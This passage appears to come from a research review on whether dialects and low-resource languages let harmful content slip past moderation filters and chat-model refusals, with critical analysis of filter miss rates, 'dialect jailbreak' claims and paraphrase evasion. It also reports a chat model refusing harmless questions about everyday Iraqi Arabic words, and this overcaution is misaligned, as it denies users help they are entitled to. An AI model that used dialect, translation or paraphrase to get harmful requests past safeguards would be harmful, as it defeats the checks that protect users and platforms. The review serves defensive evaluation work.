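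Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether short messages were toxic. The messages came in 20 matched pairs with the same content, but one version in each pair added features of African American English (AAE), such as habitual "be", missing forms of "be" and "-in'" endings. On average, the models called the AAE version toxic 9 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 models did so more often than for the other version. All 19 also rated the AAE versions as angry more often.

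This is the best evidence here that dialect itself can raise a toxicity judgement. It also suggests that grammar and informal spelling have an effect even without swear words. But 20 pairs is a small sample, and messages built from a list of features may contain more of those features than people normally use. The 9-point gap is also much smaller than the gap in false alarm rates that Sap and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and texts, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the older gap was due to content.

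Researchers who lack dialect text can try to estimate the bias from SAE text alone. *FuzzE* (Rios, 2020) did this for offensive language classifiers, but its estimates correlated only moderately with results on real AAE, so they are a poor substitute for testing on text written by AAE speakers.

### Language models as annotators and moderators

Developers now often have a language model label their training data. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets and trained classifiers on the labeled data. The classifiers flagged AAE tweets more often than SAE ones and had a higher false alarm rate on AAE. Replacing human annotators with a language model therefore didn't remove the bias.

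Telling the language model about the dialect made it assign AAE tweets to harmful categories more often, whereas people told about the dialect in Sap and colleagues' experiment rated fewer AAE tweets offensive. Perhaps the information reminded people that a phrase might be harmless in AAE, while the model associated the dialect's name with hostile language. The abstract reports no test of this explanation, and the two experiments also used different instructions and tweets.

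Newer moderation systems still react strongly to particular words. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested guard models and general-purpose language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. WildGuard, designed mainly for chatbot conversations rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, so how the writer used the word hardly affected the result. For the n-word, nearly every system matched the community's labels less often than chance would predict. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial services also flagged too many reclaimed slurs, while missing hate speech that used indirect language.

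An explicit instruction can reduce false alarms without making a model much better at distinguishing harmful uses of a word from harmless ones. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs didn't break the rules, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of the effect was like raising the threshold for flagging text.

### What a false alarm tells an evader

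Someone looking for a bypass can tell from a false alarm on harmless dialect that the classifier is responding to form. But if the dialect also raises the scores of harmful posts, using it makes detection more likely. In the earlier example, "finna" and "tryna" together added 2.77 to *z*. A threat that scored 0.73 without them would pass at a threshold of 0.80, but with them it would score 0.98 and be flagged. For people who write in the dialect, the effect is similar to lowering the threshold.

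Sap and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Among tweets that annotators had labelled hateful or offensive, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset let through 1.1% of the AAE ones and 7.9% of the white-aligned ones. The annotators may have mislabelled some harmless AAE tweets, so 1.1% isn't a reliable miss rate for real abuse. Even so, this classifier would probably catch abuse written in AAE more often than abuse written in white-aligned English.

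The effect can vary by text and model. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that adding dialect markers changed language models' hate speech verdicts more often than stating the speaker's identity, and that larger models were more stable. A classifier that scores harmless dialect posts too high may still give a threat a lower score in dialect than in SAE. The SAE version may get most of its score from a few hostile words that were common in the classifier's training data, and the score can fall if the dialect version uses hostile words that were rare there. That would fit the errors in both directions that Kim and colleagues found.

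## When harmful content in dialect goes undetected

Researchers can test whether dialect hides harmful messages from a classifier by running the SAE and dialect versions of each message through it. Kim and colleagues did this with three filters that screen requests to image generators.

### Three filters and five dialects

They gave each filter their 2,216 harmful prompts in SAE and in all five dialects. NSFW-T is a small open classifier that scores a prompt from 0 to 1 and flags it if the score is above 0.5. LatentGuard turns the prompt into a vector and flags it if the vector is similar enough to those of known harmful concepts. OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service that scores text for several categories of harm. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each filter flagged.

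| Version of the prompts | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation API | OpenAI misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% | 700 |
| AAE | 88.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% | 731 |
| Chicano English | 76.1% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 718 |
| Singapore English | 74.1% | 41.9% | 28.5% | 715 |
| Indian English | 69.4% | 34.6% | 29.8% | 702 |
| Jamaican English | 73.2% | 41.7% | 25.4% | 746 |

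The third premise of the dialect argument, that filters miss harmful content in dialect that they would flag in SAE, holds for OpenAI's filter. It flagged fewer prompts in each of the five dialects than in SAE, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Indian English. The premise mostly fails for the other two filters, which both caught more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects than in SAE.

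LatentGuard worked better on Chicano English than on SAE, with a detection rate 8 points higher and no significant change in false alarms. Kim and colleagues describe it as over-flagging harmful prompts, but flagging harmful prompts is the filter's purpose. NSFW-T also worked better on Jamaican English, where its detection rate rose slightly and its false alarm rate fell from 15.6% to 8.0%. On AAE, its detection and false alarm rates both rose by 16 to 17 points, which is more like the effect of lowering its threshold.

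Indian English is the only dialect in which all three filters caught less harmful content. NSFW-T lost 2.2 points and LatentGuard lost 2.7, which is more than OpenAI's filter lost in Chicano or Singapore English. But the Indian English prompts were nearly the same as the SAE originals. Very light editing can move a prompt from just above a filter's threshold to below it, so these losses may have little to do with Indian English grammar.

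### How large the OpenAI effect is

OpenAI's filter would miss about 700 of 1,000 of these harmful prompts in SAE. It would miss 31 more if they were all in AAE, or 46 more if they were all in Jamaican English.

The effect looks larger as a share of the prompts the filter had already blocked. The filter flagged 300 of the 1,000 SAE prompts, about 10% fewer in AAE, and 15% fewer in Jamaican English. These are net figures. If 60 flagged prompts passed in AAE while the filter newly flagged 29 others, the detection rate would fall by the same amount, but 20% of the blocked prompts would have passed. Kim and colleagues don't report the two numbers separately, so 10% and 15% are the minimum shares of blocked prompts that passed.

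The choice of prompts partly explains the filter's 70% miss rate. Of the 2,216 prompts, 795 concern cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which a general moderation service has little reason to flag. If OpenAI's filter flagged none of these, it caught 47% of the remaining prompts in SAE, and its catch rate on that group fell by 4.8 percentage points in AAE and 7.2 in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues report one rate for all 14 categories combined, so it is unclear whether the extra misses involve violence, drugs, sex or something else.

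Some of the loss could also come from rewording in general. OpenAI's filter classified 2.2% of harmful prompts differently after Kim and colleagues back-translated them, even though both versions were in SAE. The average loss across the five dialects was 2.3 points, so rewording could explain nearly all of it, but only if every changed result was a lost flag. That is unlikely, since rewording usually changes some results in each direction, and the back-translated prompts scored only slightly lower on average.

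### Typing errors matched for size

To test whether any unfamiliar text would cause these misses, not just dialect, Kim and colleagues also gave the filters the SAE prompts with random letters replaced, deleted or swapped. They added enough errors to match each dialect version's distance from the original in CLIP. They repeated this with five sets of random errors and averaged the filters' responses.

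The part of the change that unfamiliarity of this size doesn't explain is then

remainder = change with dialect − change with matched typing errors

For OpenAI's filter, the results in percentage points of detection were as follows. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with matched typing errors | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | −3.11 | −1.16 | −1.96 |
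| Chicano English | −1.85 | −0.32 | −1.53 |
| Singapore English | −1.49 | −0.40 | −1.09 |
| Indian English | −0.23 | −0.30 | +0.07 |
| Jamaican English | −4.60 | −2.79 | −1.81 |

Typing errors alone reproduce over a third of the loss in AAE and about 60% of the loss in Jamaican English, which doesn't fit Kim and colleagues' description of their effect as negligible. Subtracting that effect leaves similar remainders, about 20 extra misses per 1,000 prompts in AAE and 18 in Jamaican English. The Jamaican prompts probably got through more often because their spelling and vocabulary were further from SAE.

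The control result is much clearer for the other two filters. Typing errors lowered their detection rates in every comparison, by up to 6.6 points, while dialect mostly raised them. For AAE, the remainder was 20 points for NSFW-T and 19 for LatentGuard. In one example, NSFW-T scored a prompt about a thief breaking into a van at 0.56 in SAE and 0.93 in AAE. Five versions with typing errors scored between 0.07 and 0.43. Unfamiliarity can't explain why the AAE version scored higher, so NSFW-T must have reacted to something more specific in it.

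The matching is imperfect because two texts that are equally far from the original according to CLIP may not be equally unfamiliar to OpenAI's classifier, whose design isn't public. Random typing errors also damage words that reveal harm, such as "grotesque" and "fleshy" in a prompt about a monster, while the dialect version keeps them intact. Subtracting the effect of the errors then makes the dialect-specific loss look too small. The remainder also includes the effect of any slang the converting model added, so it doesn't measure the effect of grammar alone.

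### Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic

Kim and colleagues repeated the test of OpenAI's filter in German and Arabic. The filter flagged 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian, a drop of 7.72 percentage points. In Arabic, it flagged 27.7% in the formal written standard and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic, a drop of 2.48 points. False alarms hardly changed in either language.

This filter lost about a quarter of its flags on the Bavarian prompts, the largest loss the study found for it, but the evidence is weaker than for the English dialects. A language model translated each prompt from English into Standard German and then into Bavarian, and the back-translation check and the typing-error control covered only the English dialects. Bavarian also has no standard spelling, and Kim and colleagues told the model to spell words as they sound, so many common words would have reached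 the tokenizer in rare forms. Bavarian speakers improvise their spelling too, so the filter may well miss more of what they write, but the cause could be spelling more than grammar.

### Disinformation in 50 dialects

Lucas and colleagues tested a different kind of harm, disinformation, in many more dialects. They gave their converted claims in 50 dialects to 16 detectors, which label each claim real or fake. Ten were trained on labelled SAE examples, and the other six were language models given only an instruction.

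The results are mostly F1 scores, given out of 100. The formula is

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

Lucas and colleagues calculate one F1 for fake claims and one for real claims, then average the two. Suppose a test has 500 fake and 500 real claims, and a detector makes 15 mistakes on each kind. Its average F1 is 97.0. That score falls to 95.0 whether dialect makes the detector miss 20 more fake claims or label 20 more real claims as fake. A lower average F1 therefore shows that dialect made the detector worse, but not that more fake claims got past it.

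On claims written by people, nine of the ten trained detectors scored 1.4 to 3.6 points lower in dialect. Seven of them lost 1.4 or 1.5 points, and dEFEND, an older design, lost the most. The tenth detector, CT-BERT, gained 11.4 points. Lucas and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on tweets about COVID-19 made it a poor match for SAE news. On claims written by AI, the trained detectors scored slightly higher in dialect, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

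These losses came partly from missed false claims and partly from false alarms. For human-written text, the main problem in 33 of the 50 dialects was extra misses, and the miss rate rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 14 more misses per 1,000 false claims. For AI-written text, the main problem in all 50 dialects was extra false alarms, with an average rise of 0.6 percentage points.

When the material mixed human and AI writing, dialect raised the miss rate for false claims by 27.1 points for RoBERTa and 29.1 for XLM-RoBERTa, a related model trained on many languages. That is a serious bypass, but both detectors lost only about 1.5 points of F1 on human-written text alone. Lucas and colleagues attribute the failures to training in a single language, though they list XLM-RoBERTa as multilingual, and BERT, which isn't, held up well. Without an explanation, nobody could predict which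 other detectors have the same weakness.

Lucas and colleagues also examined 31,189 errors caused by dialect, of which 27,020 were false alarms and 4,169 were misses, a ratio of 6.5 to 1. So when dialect changed a correct verdict, it usually led the detector to label a true claim fake. The ratio depends partly on how many true and false claims the test contained and which detectors contributed errors, so it isn't the ratio of the two error rates. That may be why it seems at odds with the 33 dialects where misses were the main problem. Informal writing probably also contributed to the false alarms, because tweets made up a third of the test data but 72% of the false alarms.

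In about three-quarters of the misses, the detector was more than 95% confident in its wrong answer. Lowering the threshold slightly would therefore catch few of them. Some of these claims may also be ones that the conversion rules garbled.

### Detectors that gave no answer

The six language models that received only an instruction scored much lower. The SAE column is calculated from the dialect score and the reported loss.

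| Language model | F1 in SAE (calculated) | F1 in dialect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89.3 | 78.3 | −11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 67.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 75.8 | 48.4 | −27.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0 | 26.6 | −11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 33.7 | 22.1 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.1 | 0.2 | −1.9 |

Abstentions may explain part of these losses, which look far more useful to an evader than the 1.5 points a typical trained detector loses. Lucas and colleagues report abstention rates of 58% to 98%, meaning that the models often gave no usable verdict. Abstentions can lower an F1 score a great deal even if the verdicts are good. For example, a model might receive 50 fake and 50 real claims, label ten of each correctly, and not answer for the other 80. Its F1 is 33 if the unanswered claims count as failures to identify the right class, and 100 if they are left out.

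Llama-3.2-1B's score of 0.2 almost certainly reflects missing answers. A model that labelled everything fake would score about 33 on an evenly divided test. To score 0.2 while giving answers, it would have to be wrong nearly every time, and reversing those answers would then make it an excellent detector. It also scored only 2.1 in SAE, so dialect isn't the main reason it failed.

Whether an abstention helps an evader depends on how the platform handles it. If the platform publishes everything its detector doesn't label fake, an unanswered claim gets through. If it sends unanswered claims to a person, the dialect version may receive closer attention than the SAE one.

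Other figures for these models are hard to reconcile. Lucas and colleagues report that Mistral-7B missed 99.3% of the false claims in dialect. A detector with that miss rate couldn't have an average F1 above about 51, even if it made no mistakes on true claims, yet the reported score is 78.3. Each of the six models also has identical scores for human and AI text. Lucas and colleagues think the models can't tell the two kinds apart, but it seems more likely that one combined score appears in both columns.

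They also tried different instructions, and the loss in dialect ranged from about 11 points with the best one to as much as 74 with one that assigned the model a role. This suggests that the weakness depends on the prompt, although they concluded that it doesn't. For Llama-3.2-3B, adding a few SAE examples reduced the loss from 63 points to 19. A good part of the measured loss therefore probably comes from models failing to follow the instruction. The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about larger systems.

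### Hate speech verdicts that flip

*Who Speaks Matters* tests language models as hate speech classifiers. Its first version, from 2024, used 3,000 posts from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, of which 600 were hateful. The researchers either put a phrase stating the speaker's ethnicity in front of each post or had Llama-3-8B rewrite the post in a dialect. They used African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean versions and counted how often the models' verdict changed. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the five.

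| Classifying model | Verdicts flipped by stated ethnicity | Verdicts flipped by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |

The 2024 version is inconsistent about which way verdicts flipped more often. Its introduction reports more flips among posts first judged harmless. Its results section reports that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B mostly kept their harmless verdicts, while most models changed hateful verdicts to harmless ones. The results section is probably more reliable because it discusses the measurements directly, and it suggests that dialect can help hateful posts evade detection. Among posts first judged harmless, the African American and Jamaican versions were the most likely to be relabelled "hateful", the same false alarm problem that other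 studies found for AAE.

If the results section is right, changing the dialect could let many hateful posts escape detection. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on 8.5% of the African American versions, or about 256 of 3,000 posts. If all of these had first been judged hateful, about 43% of the hateful posts would have escaped detection. The true share must be lower, because some of the posts had first been judged harmless.

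It must also be lower because some of the rewritten posts were no longer hateful. For 372 of the 15,000 dialect versions, Llama-3-8B refused to rewrite the post, and its refusal replaced the post. A classifier that labels a refusal harmless is correct. If the refusals were spread evenly over the five dialects and all replaced hateful posts, they could account for 74 of GPT-4 Turbo's 256 flips.

Other versions changed the message. One post expressed a wish to shoot some children, and the "British" version said that a good bashing would sort them out. The classifier, Llama-3-8B, labelled the original hateful and the rewrite not hateful. The researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and thought that they kept their meaning, but this published example didn't. Such softening might explain why British versions so often changed the verdict from hateful to not hateful, even though British English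 is not rare in training data.

The 2025 version of *Who Speaks Matters* reached the same overall result with a somewhat different set of models. The size and direction of the flips in the 2024 version are too uncertain to calculate a bypass rate from.

### Toxicity ratings across 60 varieties

Language models might also shift their ratings slightly without changing a verdict. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) had five models rate 380 sentences from 1 (neutral) to 5 (threats or severe hate speech). Each sentence appeared in 60 varieties from ten groups of related languages, including Arabic, Bengali, English and Finnish. Rule-based programs and machine translation produced most of the versions.

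For each sentence, they took the difference between the rating in each dialect and the rating in the standard variety. They squared the differences, averaged them across dialects and took the square root, which gives a typical deviation. Averaging this over sentences and dividing by 4, the largest possible deviation, leads to the score:

dialect consistency = 1 − average deviation / 4

GPT-4.1 had a dialect consistency of 90.8%, which means its ratings typically deviated by about 0.37 points across dialects on the five-point scale. A one-point change in one of seven dialects would produce roughly that deviation. Its agreement with human ratings was only 57.2% on a similar measure, a typical deviation of 1.7 points. For this model, dialect was a much smaller source of disagreement than the general difficulty of matching human judgments of toxicity.

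A model that rated every sentence 1 would be perfectly consistent across dialects but would catch nothing, so a consistent classifier isn't necessarily a good one. Squaring the differences also removes their direction, so the score is the same whether dialect makes a threat look milder or a harmless remark look worse. Even when dialect lowers a rating, it creates a bypass only if it moves the rating below the operator's threshold.

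Missing answers complicate this comparison too. Faisal and colleagues could calculate a model's consistency only for sentences it had rated in every variety. GPT-4.1 did so for all 380 sentences, Mistral's NeMo for 61 and Google's Gemma for 13, so the scores for NeMo and Gemma are weak evidence of how they handle the other sentences.

### Whether an evader could rely on dialect

The strongest evidence of a bypass is for OpenAI's Moderation API, which misses more harmful image prompts when they are written in AAE or Jamaican English. Detection drops less for Chicano and Singapore English and more for Bavarian, though the Bavarian result was less carefully tested. Most trained disinformation detectors show a similarly small drop, and two show a large drop under one set of conditions. Language models that judge hate speech may have a considerable weakness, but researchers cannot yet separate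 it from the effects of refusals and softened wording.

To exploit this, a person would first have to know which filter a product uses. An AAE version is 3 points less likely than the SAE original to trigger OpenAI's filter, but 16 points more likely to trigger NSFW-T and 15 points more likely to trigger LatentGuard. If the product is equally likely to use any of the three, switching to AAE raises the chance of a flag by about 9 points on average. Jamaican English raises it by about half a point, and Indian English lowers it by less than 2 points.

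If the net losses are close to the real chance of success, even someone who knew that the filter was OpenAI's would usually fail, because about 85% of blocked prompts would still be blocked in Jamaican English. Trying all five dialects would help if different prompts got through in each one, since the net losses would then add up to about 38% of the original flags. If mostly the same prompts get through in every dialect, further attempts add little beyond the first 15%. Kim and colleagues don't report how much these groups of prompts overlap.

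Ordinary paraphrase seems to evade filters far more often. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* tested commercial classifiers and found that OpenAI's filter passed 65% of the Reddit comments it had first flagged after a language model paraphrased them. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the 15% above, because it covers comments rather than image requests and some of the paraphrases had become harmless. But the gap is large, and paraphrasing doesn't require the writer to know a dialect.

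Getting a prompt past the text filter also doesn't guarantee a harmful picture. Kim and colleagues tested two safeguards that act while the image generator is working. PromptGuard adds a trained safety instruction to the prompt's vectors, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture away from harmful content as it forms. They tested them on prompts that had produced harmful pictures in both versions with the safeguards off. With PromptGuard on, 14% of the SAE prompts still produced one, compared with 5% of the Jamaican prompts. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the figures were 66% and 54%. Jamaican, the dialect that did best against OpenAI's text filter, therefore did worse than SAE against both safeguards. The only significant change in the evader's favour was for Indian English under PromptGuard, from 12% to 15%.

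Whether bypasses happen often enough to matter, as the fourth premise claims, is a different question for a platform than for an evader. If a service that relied on OpenAI's filter received a million harmful prompts in AAE, a 3.11-percentage-point drop in detection would let through about 31,000 more than if the prompts were in SAE, even if nobody was trying to evade the filter.

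## Whether dialect weakens refusals in chat models

The chat model can still refuse a prompt that gets past the input guard. Dialect could make a refusal less likely, even if it had no effect on the guard, because a chat model learns to follow requests and to refuse them at different stages. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text in many languages and dialects. They train it to refuse later, with far fewer examples, mostly in English. The model may therefore be able to follow a request in a dialect that its refusal training barely covered.

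Very strange wording may avoid a refusal and still get a useless reply. A low refusal rate therefore isn't enough to show that dialect works as a bypass. It works only if it weakens refusals more than it makes the answers worse.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The best evidence that a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it comes from tests in different languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open chat models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in ten languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages (those with little text online), such as Swahili and Khmer. They refused about 10% of the harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

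To find out whether the models had failed to recognise the harm, Aziz and colleagues examined the vectors inside them. Using the common languages, they averaged the vectors of harmful requests (*μ*ₕ) and of harmless ones (*μ*ₙ), and took the direction from one average to the other:

*v* = (*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₙ) / ‖*μ*ₕ − *μ*ₙ‖

A request with the vector *h* has the harmfulness score *s* = *h·v*. In most languages, including low-resource ones, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. So the models kept much of the information needed to tell the two apart. But in low-resource languages, harmful requests scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

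Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model tends to refuse when *s* is above 5. Harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 1 in English and −2 in Khmer. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is nearly as wide in Khmer, but a typical harmful request in Khmer scores below 5, so the model tends to answer it. The model is like a classifier whose threshold suits English but is too high for Khmer.

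*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar loss in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produced in English.

English dialects might have a weaker version of this problem. An AAE request shares most of its words with the SAE version, so its score probably moves much less than a Khmer translation's would. This is a guess based on the mechanism and needs testing on dialect.

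### The "dialect jailbreak" claim

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) claim that AAE and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) bring refusals close to zero, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak". A jailbreak usually means a prompt that gets a model to do something harmful that its developers trained it to refuse, but Haq and Saldías tested no harmful requests. They leave to future work whether the effect extends to such requests.

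Each prompt was an instruction to respond in one sentence, followed by the opening of a Wikipedia sentence about gender, race, religion or politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The instruction had six versions. Three were in SAE and introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three had no introduction and were in AAE, Singlish and SAE, with the SAE version serving as the control. The Wikipedia text was the same in all six versions.

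Haq and Saldías ran the prompts through two open models, Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Qwen never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma, which received 2,201 prompts in each version.

| Instruction | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, user introduced as Black | 7 | 630 | 28.9% |
| SAE, user introduced as White | 15 | 440 | 20.7% |
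| SAE, user introduced as Singaporean | 6 | 408 | 18.8% |
| AAE, no introduction | 3 | 116 | 5.4% |
| SAE, no introduction (control) | 5 | 95 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no introduction | 2 | 16 | 0.8% |

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 non-compliant replies were hard refusals, in which it declined to answer, for example by citing a safety policy. The rest were soft refusals, in which it asked for more text or context. One such reply was "Please provide the full prompt", which is a sensible response to a fragment like "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". Haq and Saldías count these replies as refusals because the user didn't get the sentence they asked for. That is a reasonable way to measure quality of service, but a request for the rest of a sentence is poor evidence about safety training.

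The large drop in non-compliance, from 28.9% to 5.4% (23.5 percentage points), comes from comparing a user introduced as Black with a user who writes in AAE. But the second instruction both adds the dialect and drops the introduction. In the control, which drops the introduction but stays in SAE, the rate is 4.5%, an even larger drop. The rate with AAE is 0.9 points higher than in the control, a difference that could easily be chance, so AAE did no better than plain SAE at reducing non-compliance.

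The figures for the White user show the same thing. Deleting the introduction cut non-compliance from 20.7% to 4.5%, even though both instructions were in SAE.

The paper's statistical analysis obscures this. The paper reports that "implicit dialect" multiplies the odds of refusal by 0.0155, a fall of about 98%. In a model of this kind, that number applies to the reference group, here the White user, whose "implicit dialect" version is the SAE control. The figure therefore measures the effect of deleting the introduction. In the same analysis, AAE is 0.6 points above the control and Singlish is 3.5 points below it, close to the differences in the table.

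Singlish is the only version that did clearly better than the control, with 82 fewer non-compliant replies. Soft refusals account for 79 of that drop, so the Singlish instruction mainly stopped Gemma from asking for more text. Haq and Saldías used only one instruction per dialect, so the effect of Singlish is hard to separate from the effect of that particular sentence. For instance, the Singlish instruction asked for an "answer" where the control asked for a "response", and a model told to write an answer may be less likely to ask for the rest of the prompt. Testing several Singlish instructions written by speakers, each with a closely matched SAE version, would help separate the two effects.

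Haq and Saldías also argue that people who write in dialect get "less sanitized" answers. They used a classifier to estimate, from 0 to 1, how negatively each reply portrayed its subject. Scores were 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish than for the control, differences few readers would notice. As an example, they quote a blunt line about a former US congressman's corruption conviction and present it as a reply to a dialect prompt. But in their list of replies, that line is Qwen's answer to the SAE control. Gemma's answer to the Singlish version doesn't mention the congressman's legal troubles.

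One result holds up, though it concerns identity rather than dialect. The introductions for the Black and White users differed by one word, and Gemma failed to comply 8.2 percentage points more often for the Black user. A chatbot that stores facts about its users could treat them unequally in this way without their knowing.

### Tests on matched requests

A small experiment in December 2025 compared SAE and AAE directly, with no identity stated in either. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered each version of several open-ended requests ten times, including one for a quick way to make money, and GPT-4o rated how well the answers met the aims of being helpful and harmless. The ratings were nearly identical for the two dialects. Few of the requests called for a refusal, and a chatbot wrote the AAE versions, so the result is only modest evidence against a dialect effect.

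A later step in the experiment showed that such an effect is possible. After further training on about 7,000 examples that paired AAE requests with bad medical advice and SAE requests with good advice, the model gave considerably worse answers to AAE requests. It could evidently already distinguish the dialects, but its original training had not taught it to treat them differently.

Chat models can also refuse AAE prompts more often than SAE prompts, which does not help an evader. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of AAE prompts and 39% of SAE prompts when asked to rate people's traits from their tweets. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused in either dialect.

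None of these experiments used a large set of requests that a model ought to refuse. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) did so for Arabic in *SalamahBench*. They collected 8,270 harmful prompts in formal written Arabic and had Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. They gave all six versions to three chat models built for Arabic. Qwen Guard judged whether each answer was unsafe, with "controversial" answers counted as unsafe. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers across eleven categories of harm, weighted equally.

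| Chat model | Unsafe answers, standard Arabic | Unsafe answers, average of five dialects | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.6% | −0.8 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | +1.5 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 25.4% | +3.9 |

The change for ALLaM is too small to distinguish from zero. Dialect made Fanar and Karnak slightly less safe. Karnak's share of safe answers fell by 3.9 points from 78.5% in standard Arabic, a net loss of about one safe answer in twenty.

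Abdelnasser and colleagues counted unsafe answers rather than missing refusals, so harmless replies that weren't refusals didn't inflate the result. The guard model's trouble with dialect probably didn't affect the result much either, because over 98% of the 1,440 Arabic models' replies that human experts checked were in standard Arabic, whichever variety the prompt was in. The experts agreed with Qwen Guard about safety on 85% of the replies they checked. The quality of the translations is less certain, because native speakers checked only a sample of 120, all in Egyptian Arabic.

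A general multilingual model, Qwen 3.8, was much safer to begin with, but its rate of unsafe answers rose by a larger proportion, from 1.3% in standard Arabic to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Probably more than half of that rise came from one of the eleven categories, intellectual property, where the rate went from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. That increase alone adds 1.3 to 2.7 points to the average. The rate for requests about privacy stayed below 1% in every variety of Arabic.

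The evidence on Chinese also points to a small effect. Xu (2026) found in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* that plain translation into classical Chinese, Shanghainese or Cantonese overcame refusals only 0 to 8% of the time, and that dialect did not explain why stronger attacks succeeded.

Dialect can also cause needless refusals. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 AI systems on Iraqi Arabic, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused any questions. In each of three separate runs, it blocked the same seven harmless questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, including those for "now", "good" and "children". It blocked none of the questions in standard Arabic.

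Alseelawi and Aljumaily attribute these refusals to the model's safety training, but it seems more likely that a separate classifier stopped the requests. The service returned no text and labelled the questions as forbidden "cyber" content, while two related Claude models without the extra safeguards answered everything. If a classifier was responsible, the refusals are false alarms like those other filters produce on AAE, and retraining the chat model to refuse less wouldn't fix them.

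### Changing the language instead

Switching to another language changes nearly every word, and researchers have documented its effect on refusals for longer than that of dialect. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating unsafe prompts into low-resource languages could get them past GPT-4's safeguards, as Xu recounts. Aziz and colleagues measured a drop of 44 points between common and low-resource languages, about eleven times Karnak's average loss in Arabic dialects. One figure is based on refusals and the other on unsafe answers, but the gap is hard to explain by that alone.

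Nigerian Pidgin falls between a dialect and a foreign language because it takes most of its vocabulary from English but has its own grammar. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares it with English and Yoruba, a language unrelated to English, across six models. The models refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin. For political manipulation, they refused 40% in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba. The political manipulation results fit the idea that refusals weaken as the wording moves further from English, though the results for harmful instructions show that a considerable change in wording doesn't always weaken them.

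Models can refuse less often without giving harmful answers more often. *TukaBench* (2026) reports that models refused less in African languages than in English, but that harmful answers didn't consistently increase. The clearest change was a sharp rise in replies that neither refused nor provided the harmful content.

English is not always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers to 315 prompts in ten languages from five companies' commercial models. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for how much its answers vary. Of these, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Many configurations share an underlying model, so the 22 represent far fewer separate models. But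 they span three companies' products, which still rules out a simple rule that less common languages are less safe.

Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues don't know why the Bengali rate was lower. They found signs that Grok had misunderstood the request in only 2.2% of its answers, too few to explain the gap.

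To separate the possible causes of a failure, they used a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the "pupil" is a model configuration and a "correct" answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = *σ*(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

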